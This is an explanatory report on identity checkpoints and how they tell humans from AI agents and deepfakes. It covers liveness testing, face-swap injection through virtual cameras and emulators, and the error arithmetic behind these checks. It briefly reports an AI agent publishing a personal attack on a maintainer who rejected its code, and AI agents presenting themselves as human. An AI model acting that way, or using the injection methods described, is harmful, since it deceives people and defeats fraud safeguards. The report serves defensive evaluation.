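# Distinguishing humans from AI agents at identity checkpoints

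## What an identity checkpoint has to establish

An identity checkpoint is any point where a service decides whether to admit someone or something based on a claim about who or what it is. Banks run checkpoints when customers open accounts, employers when they hire remotely, websites when users sign up, and public services before they pay benefits. For most of the internet's history, checkpoint designers could assume that a human was at the other end and that imitating a particular person took skill and time. Generative models, which produce text, images, voices and video on request, have weakened both assumptions. They also power AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, such as browsing or buying, for a user who has often openly asked for it.

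Opening a bank account by phone is a typical case. The applicant photographs a passport or identity card and takes a selfie, and the bank compares the two. According to Dutch News' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026), one man got past such a check at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO dozens of times by submitting doctored images of his own face alongside other people's identity documents. Some of the documents came from social media, and others from people who had answered an advert for a flat in Amsterdam and sent a copy of their ID on request. The fraud surfaced when one application paired a woman's ID with a selfie of a man. The defendant said he knew nothing about any deepfakes and somebody else had made the images after taking over his computer remotely.

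The Amsterdam court sentenced the man in June 2026 to two and a half years in prison for defrauding ABN Amro with deepfakes. Six months of the sentence are suspended, and he owes the bank a little over €13,000, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026). Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto's van slachtoffers* (2026), an item on a Dutch news aggregator, puts the final count at 47 accounts over several months. Some were used for scams in which a caller poses as the victim's bank.

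The man was a human being, and so were the people whose documents he used. A flawless test for bots would have let him through every time. A bank in ABN AMRO's position really has four things to find out:

1. Is a living person present?
2. Which person is it?
3. Has this person enrolled before?
4. Who authorised this act?

Existing standards treat some of these separately. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describe remote enrolment in three steps. The service first collects a document and personal details and checks whether they identify one unique person among its users ("resolution"). It then confirms that the document is genuine and the details are accurate ("validation"), and finally that the document belongs to the applicant ("verification"). It opens the account and attaches a means of logging in only after all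 three steps.

NIST sets a different error limit for each biometric task. When software compares one selfie with one document photo, it may wrongly declare a match at most once in 10,000 comparisons of different people, and wrongly miss a match at most once in 100 comparisons of the same person. When it searches for the applicant's face among everyone already enrolled, at most one search in 1,000 may return the wrong person. Liveness detection, which decides whether a captured face, voice or other trait comes from a living person at the sensor, must keep the success rate of impostor attacks below 7%. A system can meet one of these limits and miss another. At ABN AMRO, a search for duplicates might have revealed the same man recurring across the applications, but only if enough of his own face remained after the doctoring.

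Authorisation is a separate problem, because it can fail even when the person at the keyboard is legitimate. In *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, DiResta describes how an employee of the engineering company Arup wired about $25.5 million to criminals after a video conference with the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of them deepfakes. The employee was a live human, was the right employee, and was entitled to use the payment system, but nobody had established that the chief financial officer ordered the payment. McConvey (2026), in *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud*, reports a larger loss, in which fraudsters using AI impersonation took €95 million from Fideuram.

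### Humans, bots and agents

To decide whether to accept an AI agent, an identity checkpoint has to establish who sent it and what it may do on that person's behalf. Suppose a customer tells an agent to open a savings account, and a fraudster tells another agent to open forty accounts under stolen names. The bank may want the customer's business, but it has to refuse the fraudster's agent, and a detector that correctly labels both as software doesn't help the bank tell them apart. A check that only separates humans from bots would also turn away an honest agent that admits it is software and let in a dishonest one that imitates a person well enough.

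DiResta, who studies online manipulation at Georgetown University, distinguishes between an agent acting *as* a person (impersonation), *on behalf of* a person (as a delegated tool) and *instead of* a person (substituting its own judgment). When outsiders can no longer tell which of these an agent is doing, responsibility becomes unclear. DiResta calls this "attribution collapse".

Her examples show that knowing whether a participant is automated settles little. An agent with access to its owner's WhatsApp began answering in a group chat and acknowledged being a bot when asked. The moderator removed it and made the group humans-only. A clearly labelled note-taking agent joined a webinar, and the participants let it stay. A third agent, called MJ Rathbun, submitted code to the open-source charting project matplotlib. When the maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected the code, the agent published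 a blog post attacking him personally. Its human operator stayed hidden and never had to answer for the attack.

Companies have started to build products around this distinction. World, which issues digital credentials based on iris scans, argues in a white paper quoted in Biometric Update's *Are we human or are we agents* that people's agents should be "not blocked as bots but recognized to act on a human's behalf". World sells the credential that would do this, so its argument is partly a sales pitch. Still, a shop or bank that blocks all software will also block paying customers who use agents to act for them. In October 2026, World launched tools for banks that combine liveness checks, cryptographic credentials and verification of AI agents, according to *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026). A bank that adopts all of these tools is asking several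 of the four questions at a single checkpoint.

### Indistinguishability and scalability

*Personhood credentials*, an influential August 2024 paper by Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, including DiResta, names two trends that have made these questions harder. The first is indistinguishability, meaning that AI systems increasingly write like people, appear as people in photos, audio and video, and act like people when they browse. The second is scalability. The cost of any given level of capability keeps falling, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not subject to the monitoring that a company applies to its own service. The group worries about the combination because online deception used to depend on human labour, which limited both its volume and its quality.

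In written conversation, people can hardly tell AI agents from humans any more. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 786 people worked in three-member teams by text chat on analytical, ethical and creative tasks. The researchers did not disclose that some teammates were AI agents. Afterwards, participants labelled an AI teammate as AI 31.7% of the time and a human teammate as AI 27.6% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. People who knew more about AI did no better. Software could classify the teammates accurately from the same conversations, so the transcripts did contain evidence of who was AI, but people relied on the wrong cues, such as how fast or how fluently a teammate replied.

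The result for voices is similar but based on much less evidence. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 listeners on 16 short scam-call clips, half of them synthetic, and they were right 37.5% of the time. That is worse than chance, which probably reflects these particular clips more than hearing in general. The clips used only two synthetic voices and two human speakers, and the humans read from scripts with the "uh"s and pauses written in, which may have made them sound artificial.

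AI-generated still images have become harder to detect with each generation of models. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites work in which detection rates dropped substantially for images from more advanced generators. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) cites earlier findings that people judged some synthetic faces to be human more often than real ones.

Live video is the exception so far. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) had 200 people hold video calls with an AI agent instructed to present itself as human. Asked afterwards how long it took them to realise they were talking to an AI, 80.5% said within ten seconds, and only 1% said they never did. Unnatural movement and tone of voice gave the agents away most often. The agents also took 3.79 seconds on average to reply, compared with about a quarter of a second for people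 in English conversation. I would treat the 80.5% with caution because the question itself revealed that the caller was an AI. Every call was also with an agent, so we can't tell how often participants would have mistaken real people for AI.

Evidence on scalability is weaker, and much of it comes from parties with a commercial interest. Barrington and colleagues built their agents largely from commercial faces, voices and language models, in 143 different pairings, which shows how accessible these components have become. DiResta repeats estimates that most web traffic is already non-human and that roughly half of new content is machine-generated, but neither figure separates deception from ordinary automation. In *AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones*, Singal (2026) reports research by Socure, which sells identity checks, suggesting that AI is drawing new people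 into consumer fraud and that offenders now target more businesses and exploit genuine identities. DiResta fears "Sybil collapse", in which one person runs a thousand convincing agents and any system that relies on counting people, such as a petition or a review site, stops working. The man with 47 bank accounts operated on a far smaller scale, but his case showed that a bank's selfie check could fail repeatedly for months.

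### Measuring the errors

Any of these checks can produce a false acceptance, which lets in someone or something the service should have stopped, or a false rejection, which turns away a genuine user. The NIST limit of one missed match in 100 permits up to 10,000 false rejections among a million genuine applicants.

Liveness detection has its own pair of error rates, defined in the international testing standard (Busch, 2024). Both concern presentation attacks, which show the sensor something false, such as a mask, a photograph or a screen. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of these attacks that the system accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users whom the system rejects as attacks. Testers calculate APCER separately for each type of fake. A product that stops every printed photograph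 but accepts 30% of silicone masks has an APCER of 30% for masks, a weakness that an average over both would hide.

The term "false positive" causes some confusion because its meaning depends on the task. In the 2017 edition of ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection*, it means a legitimate user flagged as an attacker, while in a search for duplicate faces it means a match with the wrong person.

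Most detectors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a visitor counts as suspicious. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also wrongly flags more genuine customers. AUC, short for "area under the curve", summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector scores a random attack as more suspicious than a random genuine case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

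When Barrington and colleagues ran off-the-shelf detectors on their recordings, the best text detector reached an AUC of 0.93 on one supplier's agents and 0.81 on another's, while a different text detector scored 0.50 on both. One video detector scored about 0.33, so it usually gave the human a more suspicious score than the agent. Even a detector with a decent AUC can make poor decisions, as one audio detector had an AUC of 0.75 on the first supplier's agents but was right only half the time at its working threshold.

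### Why most flags can be wrong

AUC, APCER and BPCER all leave out the base rate, the share of arrivals who are attackers or agents. If 1% of a website's 1,000,000 sign-ups come from agents, a detector that catches 95% of the agents and wrongly flags 2% of the people will flag 9,500 of the 10,000 agents and 19,800 of the 990,000 people. Only about 32% of those 29,300 flags are correct.

In general, if *b* is the base rate, *t* the share of agents caught and *f* the share of people wrongly flagged, the share of flags that are right is *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*). With the same detector, the result swings widely with the base rate:

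| Agents among 1,000,000 sign-ups | Agents flagged | People flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 950 | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| 10,000 (1%) | 9,500 | 19,800 | 32% |
| 100,000 (10%) | 95,000 | 18,000 | 84% |

Most flags are wrong because the detector flags 2% of humans, who far outnumber agents. Catching the remaining 5% of agents would barely change this. For nine in ten flags to be correct at a base rate of 1%, the detector could flag no more than about one human in 940. A pass is quite informative, because only 500 of the 970,700 sign-ups without a flag are agents, or about one in 1,900.

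A sensible operator would therefore treat a flag as a reason for a further check, not as grounds for refusal. NIST requires something similar for duplicate searches, where a service may not decline an applicant until a person has reviewed the match, since the match could be a twin. Even the 9,500 correct flags only identify automation, and some of those agents may be acting for legitimate customers.

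### Inference and proof

This arithmetic applies to detection, which uses signals from the current visit, such as a face on camera or typing rhythm, to infer that a human is present. Its error rates depend on how well generative models imitate those signals, so a figure measured this year may not hold next year.

When someone enrols for a credential, the issuer checks that they are a person. The holder then presents cryptographic evidence of that check to services, so no service has to judge the holder's face or manner again. Adler and colleagues propose a credential that proves its holder is a person without revealing which one. Their proposal relies on their claim that AI can neither pass as a person offline nor forge sound cryptography.

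A service that checks a valid credential doesn't have to interpret a suspicion score, but it depends on the issuer having enrolled the right person and on that person still being the one who uses the credential. Issuing the credential can also rely on detection. DiResta points out that many private issuers begin with a government document and often a liveness check. This is roughly the procedure that the fraudster in the ABN AMRO case defeated.

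## Liveness tests on faces and voices

The selfie check at ABN AMRO was one stage of a longer procedure. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, divide a remote identity check into three automated parts: document validation, face recognition and liveness detection. From the applicant's side, the face check usually runs like this:

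1. Capture: the applicant photographs the document and takes a selfie or a short video, while the app checks that the face is centred and large enough.
2. Matching: software converts the selfie and the document photo into two lists of numbers, built so that pictures of the same person give similar lists, and accepts the pair if the lists are close enough.
3. Liveness: a separate model scores the selfie or video for signs of a print, a mask, a screen or a synthetic face.
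4. Decision: the service combines the results and then admits the applicant, refuses, asks for another attempt or passes the case to a member of staff.

A photograph of the victim held up to the camera should pass the matching step, since it shows the victim's face, but fail the liveness step. An impostor who shows their own face should pass the liveness step but fail the matching step. A real-time face swap replaces the face of a person on camera with somebody else's while keeping the person's movements, so it threatens both steps. Amada, Kakizaki and colleagues (2025) describe this problem for banks in *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images*. The swapped face is close enough to the document photo to match, and it can perform any movement the liveness test requests because a real person is making that movement.

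Genuine applicants have to pass every step, so false rejections add up. Suppose the document software rejects 10% of genuine documents, the matching software misses 1% of genuine matches, and the liveness test rejects 5% of genuine users. If these errors are independent, about 15% of genuine applicants (1 − 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.95) are rejected at the first attempt. These rates are at the limits of official tolerances. NIST allows a 1% error rate for matching, the US government's liveness tests set their pass mark at 5%, and Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* gives the official recommendation for document errors as below 10%.

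### Matching the face to the document

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests commercial products for each of these steps at a facility in Maryland, in its Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR). Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the matching test involved 16 vendors and 1,632 volunteers. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten systems met all the minimum thresholds and five met the stricter goals. Three systems failed to match more than half of the genuine users.

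On the median system, impostors who were demographically similar to the victim produced 11 times as many false matches as random impostors. Only seven of the 16 systems kept false matches by similar impostors acceptably low. Fraudsters can often choose whose document to use, so the figure for similar impostors is probably more realistic. Shufti, one of the five vendors that met every goal, says its system made 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons. That is one in 5,000, twice the rate NIST permits for comparisons of different people in general.

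A match also proves little if the document is forged. DHS tested seven products that judge whether an identity document is genuine. One met the target for rejecting fakes and a different one met the target for accepting real documents, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. A fraudster with a good forgery that carries their own photo can pass both the face match and the liveness test, because they are a living person whose face matches the document.

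### Passive and active tests

Passive liveness tests analyse a photo or video that the applicant has submitted. Active tests require the applicant to do something on request, such as blink or turn their head. Each test works only as long as an imitator can't reproduce the property it measures.

| Test | What the software measures | What an imitator must be unable to do |
|---|---|---|
| Texture (passive) | Print dots, paper glare or the pixel pattern of a screen | Show the camera a copy with the fine detail of skin |
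| Depth (passive) | Whether the nose, cheeks and ears lie at different distances | Present a solid, face-shaped object |
| Blending (passive) | Mismatched colour or texture where a synthetic face joins the real head | Hide the join |
| Pulse (passive) | Faint changes in skin colour with each heartbeat | Give the fake a consistent pulse |
| Random gestures (active) | Whether the requested movement happens in time | Respond convincingly on the spot |
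| Coloured light (active) | Whether the face reflects a random sequence of colours from the phone's screen | Relight the fake in step with the screen |

Texture and depth tests are meant to catch physical props. A silicone mask has real depth, so a depth test won't stop it, although its surface may fail a texture test. Neither test helps much against a real-time face swap that reaches the service without passing through a camera, because the swapped video contains no paper or screen and starts from a real, three-dimensional head.

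Blending faults are more useful than the pulse signal for detecting face swaps. Amada and colleagues explain that a swap usually repaints only the face, so the new face's colours and textures may not match the rest of the picture. Dim light or video compression can erase the pulse signal. A swap also begins with footage of a living person, and some of that person's pulse may survive into the fake.

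Random gestures defeat recordings, since nobody can record the answer to an instruction they haven't seen, but they don't defeat a face swap that copies a live person's movements. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which researchers bypassed commercial services that checked only for motion. A better reason to ask for gestures is that they make the fake harder to generate. A head turned far to one side, or a hand across the mouth, forces the swap software to produce unusual images, and a passive detector can score the errors. Coloured light adds a similar difficulty, because its reflections have to change at the right moment and fall differently on the nose and the cheeks, though bright daylight can obscure them.

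Active tests also require more effort from genuine users. In an earlier DHS round, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD), active systems wrongly rejected 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of people aged 46 and over, according to Biometric Update. A service that adds gestures to stop fraud may therefore turn away older customers about twice as often as younger ones.

### The Brno study

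Firc and colleagues at Brno University of Technology ran 108 live sessions with six volunteers to test whether gestures expose real-time face swaps. Each volunteer recorded six sessions as themselves and twelve with somebody else's face. Half of the attack sessions used a tool with a model trained in advance on the target's face, and half used a tool that works from a few reference photographs (called the "trained swap" and the "photo-based swap" below). The attacks used 24 target identities, matched to the volunteers by gender and ethnic group to make the fakes more convincing. The swapped video entered the system through a virtual camera, software that other programs treat as a webcam.

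In each session, the volunteer held still for two seconds, then performed five, six or nine actions in random order, such as turning the head, smiling, covering an eye, or covering the mouth while turning. To find out what the actions added, the researchers scored the still and active parts of each session with the same publicly available image detector, which they had not trained on either tool's output.

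While the volunteers held still, the detector separated attacks from genuine sessions with an AUC of 0.878. Averaged over the actions, it reached 0.988. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from 0.032 to 0.161, so it is fairly clear that there was a gain, but its size is uncertain. With only five of the actions, the detector did almost as well as with the full set, reaching an AUC of 0.987.

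The individual gestures look much less impressive:

| What the volunteer did | AUC against the trained swap | AUC against the photo-based swap |
|---|---|---|
| Held still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changed expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turned or leaned the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covered part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Combined two actions | 0.932 | 0.867 |

No single type of gesture comes near 0.988. Part of the session-level gain may therefore come from averaging over more video, which smooths out chance errors whatever the person is doing. Comparing the full session with an equally long recording of someone holding still would show how much the movement itself contributes, but the study's still segment lasted only two seconds.

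Covering the face made the photo-based swap harder to detect, lowering the AUC from 0.910 to 0.840. This was the only one of the eight differences from holding still whose confidence interval excluded zero. The researchers ran that tool with a feature that preserves objects in front of the face, which probably explains the result, but they ran no matching sessions without the feature. They also didn't adjust for making eight comparisons, so even this finding is tentative. Still, a vendor that chose face covering because it exposed the tools of a few years ago could now be asking customers for a gesture that helps the attacker.

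Response time provided separate evidence. The median genuine user satisfied the system 3.1 seconds after the previous action, compared with 4.0 seconds for the trained swap and 3.6 for the photo-based one. All six volunteers were slower in their attack sessions, by 0.2 to 1.6 seconds. Delay alone gave an AUC of 0.732 per session. It was most informative when volunteers covered part of the face (AUC 0.800), the gesture for which image evidence against the photo-based swap was weakest.

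A bank couldn't use these timings unchanged. The delay includes the time the swap software and the virtual camera take to process each picture, and a genuine customer with an old phone or a slow connection could be just as late. The researchers also discarded sessions that timed out and kept no count of them, so the recorded delays may not represent all sessions.

The complete system combined the image scores with a requirement to finish every action in time. It accepted two of the 72 attack sessions (an APCER of 2.8%) and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions (a BPCER of 11.1%). The researchers borrow these terms from the standard for presentation attacks, which doesn't cover video fed in behind the camera. One more rejected genuine session would have raised the BPCER by almost three percentage points. All six volunteers came from one broad ethnic group and sat in diffuse daylight in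 front of the same type of setup. The study supports combining gestures with a passive detector, but its percentages are too uncertain to use as forecasts for a bank.

### Comparing the video with the enrolled photo

Most deepfake detectors judge a video without knowing whom it is supposed to show. A bank has this information from the document photo, and Amada and colleagues at NEC and the University of Tokyo built a detector that uses it.

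The detector relies on a face recognition model, *f*, which turns any picture of a face into a list of numbers describing that person's identity. For a video with frames *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on, and an enrolled photo *p*, it calculates two series of differences:

- from the photo: *f*(*x*₁) − *f*(*p*), *f*(*x*₂) − *f*(*p*), …
- from one frame to the next: *f*(*x*₂) − *f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₃) − *f*(*x*₂), …

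A neural network that processes sequences then uses both series together to classify the video as real or fake. An ordinary face match checks only whether the differences from the photo are small, while this detector also uses how those differences change over time. A swapped face can match the victim's photo in every frame and still drift slightly between frames in ways a real face doesn't.

The frame-to-frame series helps detect another type of fake, face reenactment, in which software animates an image of the victim to copy somebody else's expressions. Because the face is the victim's throughout, comparing it with the photo may reveal little, so the detector needs to pick up unnatural changes over time.

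The researchers trained the detector on a Korean collection of deepfakes. On a separate collection of celebrity videos, it beat its predecessor, which didn't use an enrolled photo, by 21.5 percentage points, but on videos from the Korean collection its advantage was only 1.5 points. The new detector also used a stronger face recognition model, so the improvement can't be attributed to the photo alone. Two other detectors were more accurate on clear video but lost more accuracy when the researchers blurred it, which matters for a service whose customers have cheap phones.

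The test was easier than a bank's task in that the reference pictures came from other videos of the same people, whereas a passport photo is small, printed and often years old. The method also depends on the enrolled photo being genuine. It could help in a case like ABN AMRO's, where the documents belonged to real victims and the fraudster altered the selfies. It would not catch a forged document with the fraudster's own photo, because the face would match the photo.

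### What independent tests have found

Vendors can train their products on public collections of fakes, and testing the products on the same collections then overstates how well they work. Howard and colleagues argue that evaluators of commercial systems therefore need newly collected or secret data. DHS provides such data, which makes its results the best public evidence on how liveness products compare.

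The earlier round, RIVTD, tested six active and 15 passive systems with 660 people and more than 1,200 presentation attacks. Two systems of each type stopped every attack, but another system let through 88% of the attacks that used screens or printouts. The median active system accepted 85% of genuine users, while the median passive system accepted all of them.

DHS then ran a tougher contest as part of RIVR. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of 12 passive systems met the standard for accepting genuine users, but only one met the standard for stopping attacks. Three of six active systems met the standard for stopping attacks, and only one of those also met the standard for accepting genuine users. Many passive products seem to sacrifice security for convenience. Paravision, which made the passive system that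 met the standard for stopping attacks, says the next-best passive system let through eight times as many attacks, or roughly 14%. If that's right, the other 11 would all exceed NIST's 7% limit on successful impostor attacks, unless the matching step stopped some of the fakes that the liveness step missed.

The base rate arithmetic shows how much the rejection of genuine users matters. The last column below assumes that 1% of applicants are attackers:

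| System | Attacks accepted | Genuine users rejected | Share of rejections that are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision, passive | 1.7% | 0.5% | 67% |
| Idemia Public Security, active | 3.3% | 4.8% | 17% |
| An anonymous active system in RIVR | 0% | about 6% | 14% |
| Brno system, active and passive | 2.8% | 11.1% | 8% |

The anonymous system caught every attack in the test, but six out of seven people it rejected would be genuine customers. Paravision's rejections would be right two times in three, and its check took 2.3 seconds, compared with 23 for Idemia's. The Brno row isn't a fair comparison of quality because the DHS attackers presented fakes to a phone camera, while the Brno attacks were live face swaps that bypassed the camera. A product that excels at detecting the first kind of attack may fail to detect the second.

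Laboratory lighting can also make a product look better than it is. Howard and colleagues, who work for the contractor SAIC and for DHS, tested nine passive systems on selfies from 634 volunteers. They used three phone models and no attacks, because they were measuring only how often each system rejected a real person. Vendors had set their products to reject 1% of real users. The researchers counted how many systems stayed below 3% on every phone.

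Seven of the nine managed it in office lighting with a staff member guiding the volunteer. Four did when volunteers took the selfie alone with an automatic app, and only one did in near darkness. A statistical model of the results predicts that a typical system rejecting 1.4% of genuine users in office light would reject 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light.

Averages hide some very high rejection rates. One system rejected nobody in office light, but in low light it rejected 66% of genuine users on an iPhone 14 and 4% on a Samsung Galaxy S22. Another system rejected up to 44% of people even in office light. A customer rejected in low light has no way of knowing that another phone or better light would have solved the problem. Buyers would need to test a product with the phones and in the rooms their own customers use, since a vendor's single BPCER may not reflect those conditions.

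None of these DHS figures measures performance against deepfakes. The 2025 liveness phase tested systems against presentation attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Remote Identity Validation Rally enters biometric PAD phase*. *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the programme would target deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents. The new deepfake testing is part of the programme's second round, RIVR-2, according to Biometric Update's *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (2026). The first round's published results are anonymous, so buyers can identify a system only if its maker claims the score.

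The Center for Identification Technology Research organised a 2026 benchmark of passive liveness on still images with Clarkson University and the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. Jadhav (2026), in *Mitek's passive liveness impresses in biometric image benchmark*, reports that the vendor Mitek performed strongly. A second independent organiser is useful because a product can do well on one laboratory's set of fakes by luck. However, a benchmark of still images can't assess the frame-to-frame drift or the delays that helped expose live swaps in Brno.

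### Speaker verification and voice clones

A bank's telephone line can apply the same two checks to a voice. Speaker verification corresponds to the face match. When a customer enrols, software converts a sample of their speech into a list of numbers that reflects features such as pitch and resonance. On later calls, it does the same with the caller's speech and accepts the caller if the two lists are close enough. Some systems require a fixed phrase, and others work with whatever the caller says.

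Testers often summarise such a system by its equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of impostors wrongly accepted equals the share of customers wrongly rejected. At that threshold, a system with an equal error rate of 2% admits two in every 100 impostors and turns away two in every 100 customers.

The equal error rate depends heavily on who the impostors are. In a conventional test they are other people speaking in their own voices, and most of them sound nothing like the customer. A voice clone is synthetic speech that a model generates from recordings of a particular person to sound like them. Many cloning systems represent the target's voice as a list of numbers much like the one that speaker verification compares, so a clone that sounds like the customer also tends to match. A low equal error rate against human impostors is therefore little evidence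 that the system will reject clones.

Anti-spoofing is the voice counterpart of liveness detection. A second model estimates whether the sound came directly from a person, from a loudspeaker or from a speech generator. When someone plays a recording into a phone, the loudspeaker distorts it and the room adds an echo. Synthetic speech that enters the call directly lacks both, so the model has to rely on faults in the speech itself, such as missing breaths, unnaturally even timing or irregularities in the fine structure of the sound. Traditional phone lines carry only frequencies up to about 3,400 hertz, so some of this evidence never reaches the bank.

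If a service averages the two scores, an excellent voice match can make up for suspicious audio, and a good clone produces that combination. Requiring the caller to pass both tests separately is safer, but it rejects more customers.

Asking the caller to repeat a random phrase stops an attacker who has only old recordings of the victim, but not one whose software can speak any text in the victim's voice or convert another person's speech into that voice as they talk. As with random gestures, the phrase is useful mainly if it makes the clone produce errors that the anti-spoofing model can detect.

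Moving a detector to new conditions can make its decisions unreliable even when it still ranks voices fairly well, as with one of the audio detectors that Barrington and colleagues tried. This can happen when a new microphone or speech generator shifts all the scores in one direction. Synthetic voices may still score higher than human ones on average, but nearly all the scores fall on the same side of the old threshold. The operator can fix this by choosing a new threshold, but only with labelled examples of the calls the service receives, including cloned voices.

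Staff can't be expected to catch by ear the fake voices that liveness tests miss. The small listening test by Bhatti and colleagues does not support trusting a voice because it sounds familiar. A bank may reasonably rely on a voice match to route a call or read out a branch's opening hours, but a match is weak grounds for releasing money unless another check confirms the caller.

### Live calls and remote interviews

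Many consequential conversations have no formal identity check. The best-known case is an Arup employee's video call with someone impersonating the company's chief financial officer, which CNN reported from Hong Kong in February 2024. The call looked like an ordinary meeting, and nobody compared the faces with enrolled photos, ran a liveness model or asked for random gestures. The fraud therefore provides little evidence about how well those tests work, but it shows that people may treat a familiar face on a call as authorisation for a payment.

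People in Barrington and colleagues' experiment said they had recognised the AI callers quickly, but those callers were fully automated and slow to reply. The result therefore offers little reassurance about face swaps, in which a human listens and answers, so the conversation can flow normally. In Brno, the swaps added a median of about one second to a gesture, a delay that a colleague might easily blame on the connection.

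An employee who grows suspicious could ask the caller to turn sideways or cover their face. The Brno results are a reason for caution, because the gains there came from software that scored every frame, and covering the face made one tool's output look more genuine to that software. A caller who passes an improvised test may just be using better tools. Calling the chief financial officer back on a known number would have been more useful at Arup, because the employee could have asked directly whether the officer had ordered the payment, without anyone having to spot a fake.

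Public agencies face the same risk. DHS holds immigration interviews and other meetings online, and Biometric Update's *DHS fears digital injection attacks, seeks solution to secure live video streams* quotes its concern that common platforms let a participant substitute a virtual camera "with no notice or awareness" to the others. The department was looking for technology to secure the video stream itself, in addition to methods for detecting fakes in the picture.

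Unlike a bank, a job interviewer usually has no trusted photo of the person on camera. An impostor therefore doesn't need to resemble anyone in particular and only has to keep the same face throughout the call. Detectors that compare the video with an enrolled photo can't be used at this stage. The employer may check an identity document weeks later, when a different person may be on camera, and a third person may do the work.

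An employer can close part of this gap by checking the document before the interview and comparing the face again at each later stage, including the first day of work. This makes it harder for one person to pass the interview and another to take the job. But the comparisons only show that the same face keeps appearing. If a candidate uses the same face swap every time and it matches a stolen document, every comparison will succeed, and the employer will still have to rely on the liveness test.

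## Defences against video injected behind the camera

In the Brno experiment, the swapped faces reached the liveness software through a virtual camera. This is an injection attack, in which someone feeds false data into the system behind the sensor. A service can respond by examining the video more closely or by asking for evidence about the device and connection that delivered it. Evidence about the device doesn't weaken as face swaps become more realistic. Its main drawback is that the device usually belongs to the person being checked.

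### Where false data can enter

A selfie travels from the camera sensor through the phone or computer, the app or browser and the network to the service, which extracts the features of the face, matches them and decides. Carta (2025), in *Injection attack*, marks nine points on this path where an attacker could interfere, grouped here by stage:

| Stage | What an attacker could change | Biometric test standard |
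|---|---|---|
| Camera sensor | What the camera sees, using a mask, photo or screen | ISO/IEC 30107 |
| Between sensor and processing | The captured picture | CEN/TS 18099 and, in future, ISO/IEC 25456 |
| Feature extraction | The software, or the features it passes on | None of these |
| Stored records | The database, or a reference on its way out of it | None of these |
| Comparison | The software, or the score it produces | None of these |
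| Decision | The final result | None of these |

Injection requires only a phone or computer that the attacker controls, whereas interfering with the last four stages generally requires breaking into the service's own systems. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first draft of an international standard, divides injection methods into two groups. In one, the attacker replaces the camera with an imitation, such as a virtual camera or an emulator (software that imitates a phone on a computer). In the other, the real camera stays in place and the attacker swaps its pictures on their way to the service, for instance on a "compromised phone", one whose built-in restrictions the owner has removed.

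### Why a certificate for masks and screens is not enough

Laboratories that test to ISO/IEC 30107 present fakes only to the sensor. Carta notes that good liveness products now detect screens easily, while injected video loses little or no quality. A product can therefore earn its certificate by recognising signs of a screen, yet have no defence against injected video.

In *X-rated Compliance Theater*, Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari (2026) tested ten companies that estimate visitors' ages from selfies for adult websites. They used content ranging from still portraits to real-time face swaps. Five companies accepted at least some of it when it was shown to the camera on a screen, nine when it was injected through an emulator and seven when it was injected through a compromised phone. The five companies that rejected everything shown on a screen all accepted at least some injected content.

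A company failed if any one combination worked within three attempts, so these counts aren't error rates. Age estimation is also easier to fool than a bank's selfie check, because the fake face only has to look adult and doesn't have to match an ID document. Even so, the results give little support to the idea that a product that stops faces shown on a screen will also stop injected video.

Two of the ten companies flashed random colours at the face. This stopped pre-recorded video on the compromised phone, but both companies still failed against the emulator, where the attacker controlled the whole video stream. Defences also varied within a company. Two companies blocked injected video when comparing a selfie with an identity document, but some of their other checks were vulnerable to an emulator.

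### How the fake arrives and what it shows

The word "deepfake" tends to blur the way a false picture arrives with what the picture shows. Researchers at the identity-check company Persona and the University at Buffalo launched a Digital Taxonomy of Fraud in September 2026 to give the industry a common language for selfie fraud, as Singal (2026), in *Beyond 'deepfake'*, reports. Persona had already separated delivery from content when it sorted 27 million selfies that failed its fraud checks in early 2026. Persona's *2026 H1 selfie fraud report* (2026) gives these totals:

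| Delivery | No AI-generated content | AI-generated content |
|---|---|---|
| Presented to the camera | 17.9 million (66.2%) | 5.4 million (20%) |
| Injected behind the camera | 2.8 million (10.3%) | 952,000 (3.5%) |

A silicone mask belongs in the top left cell and a deepfake played on a screen in the top right. The Brno face swaps belong in the bottom right, the smallest cell.

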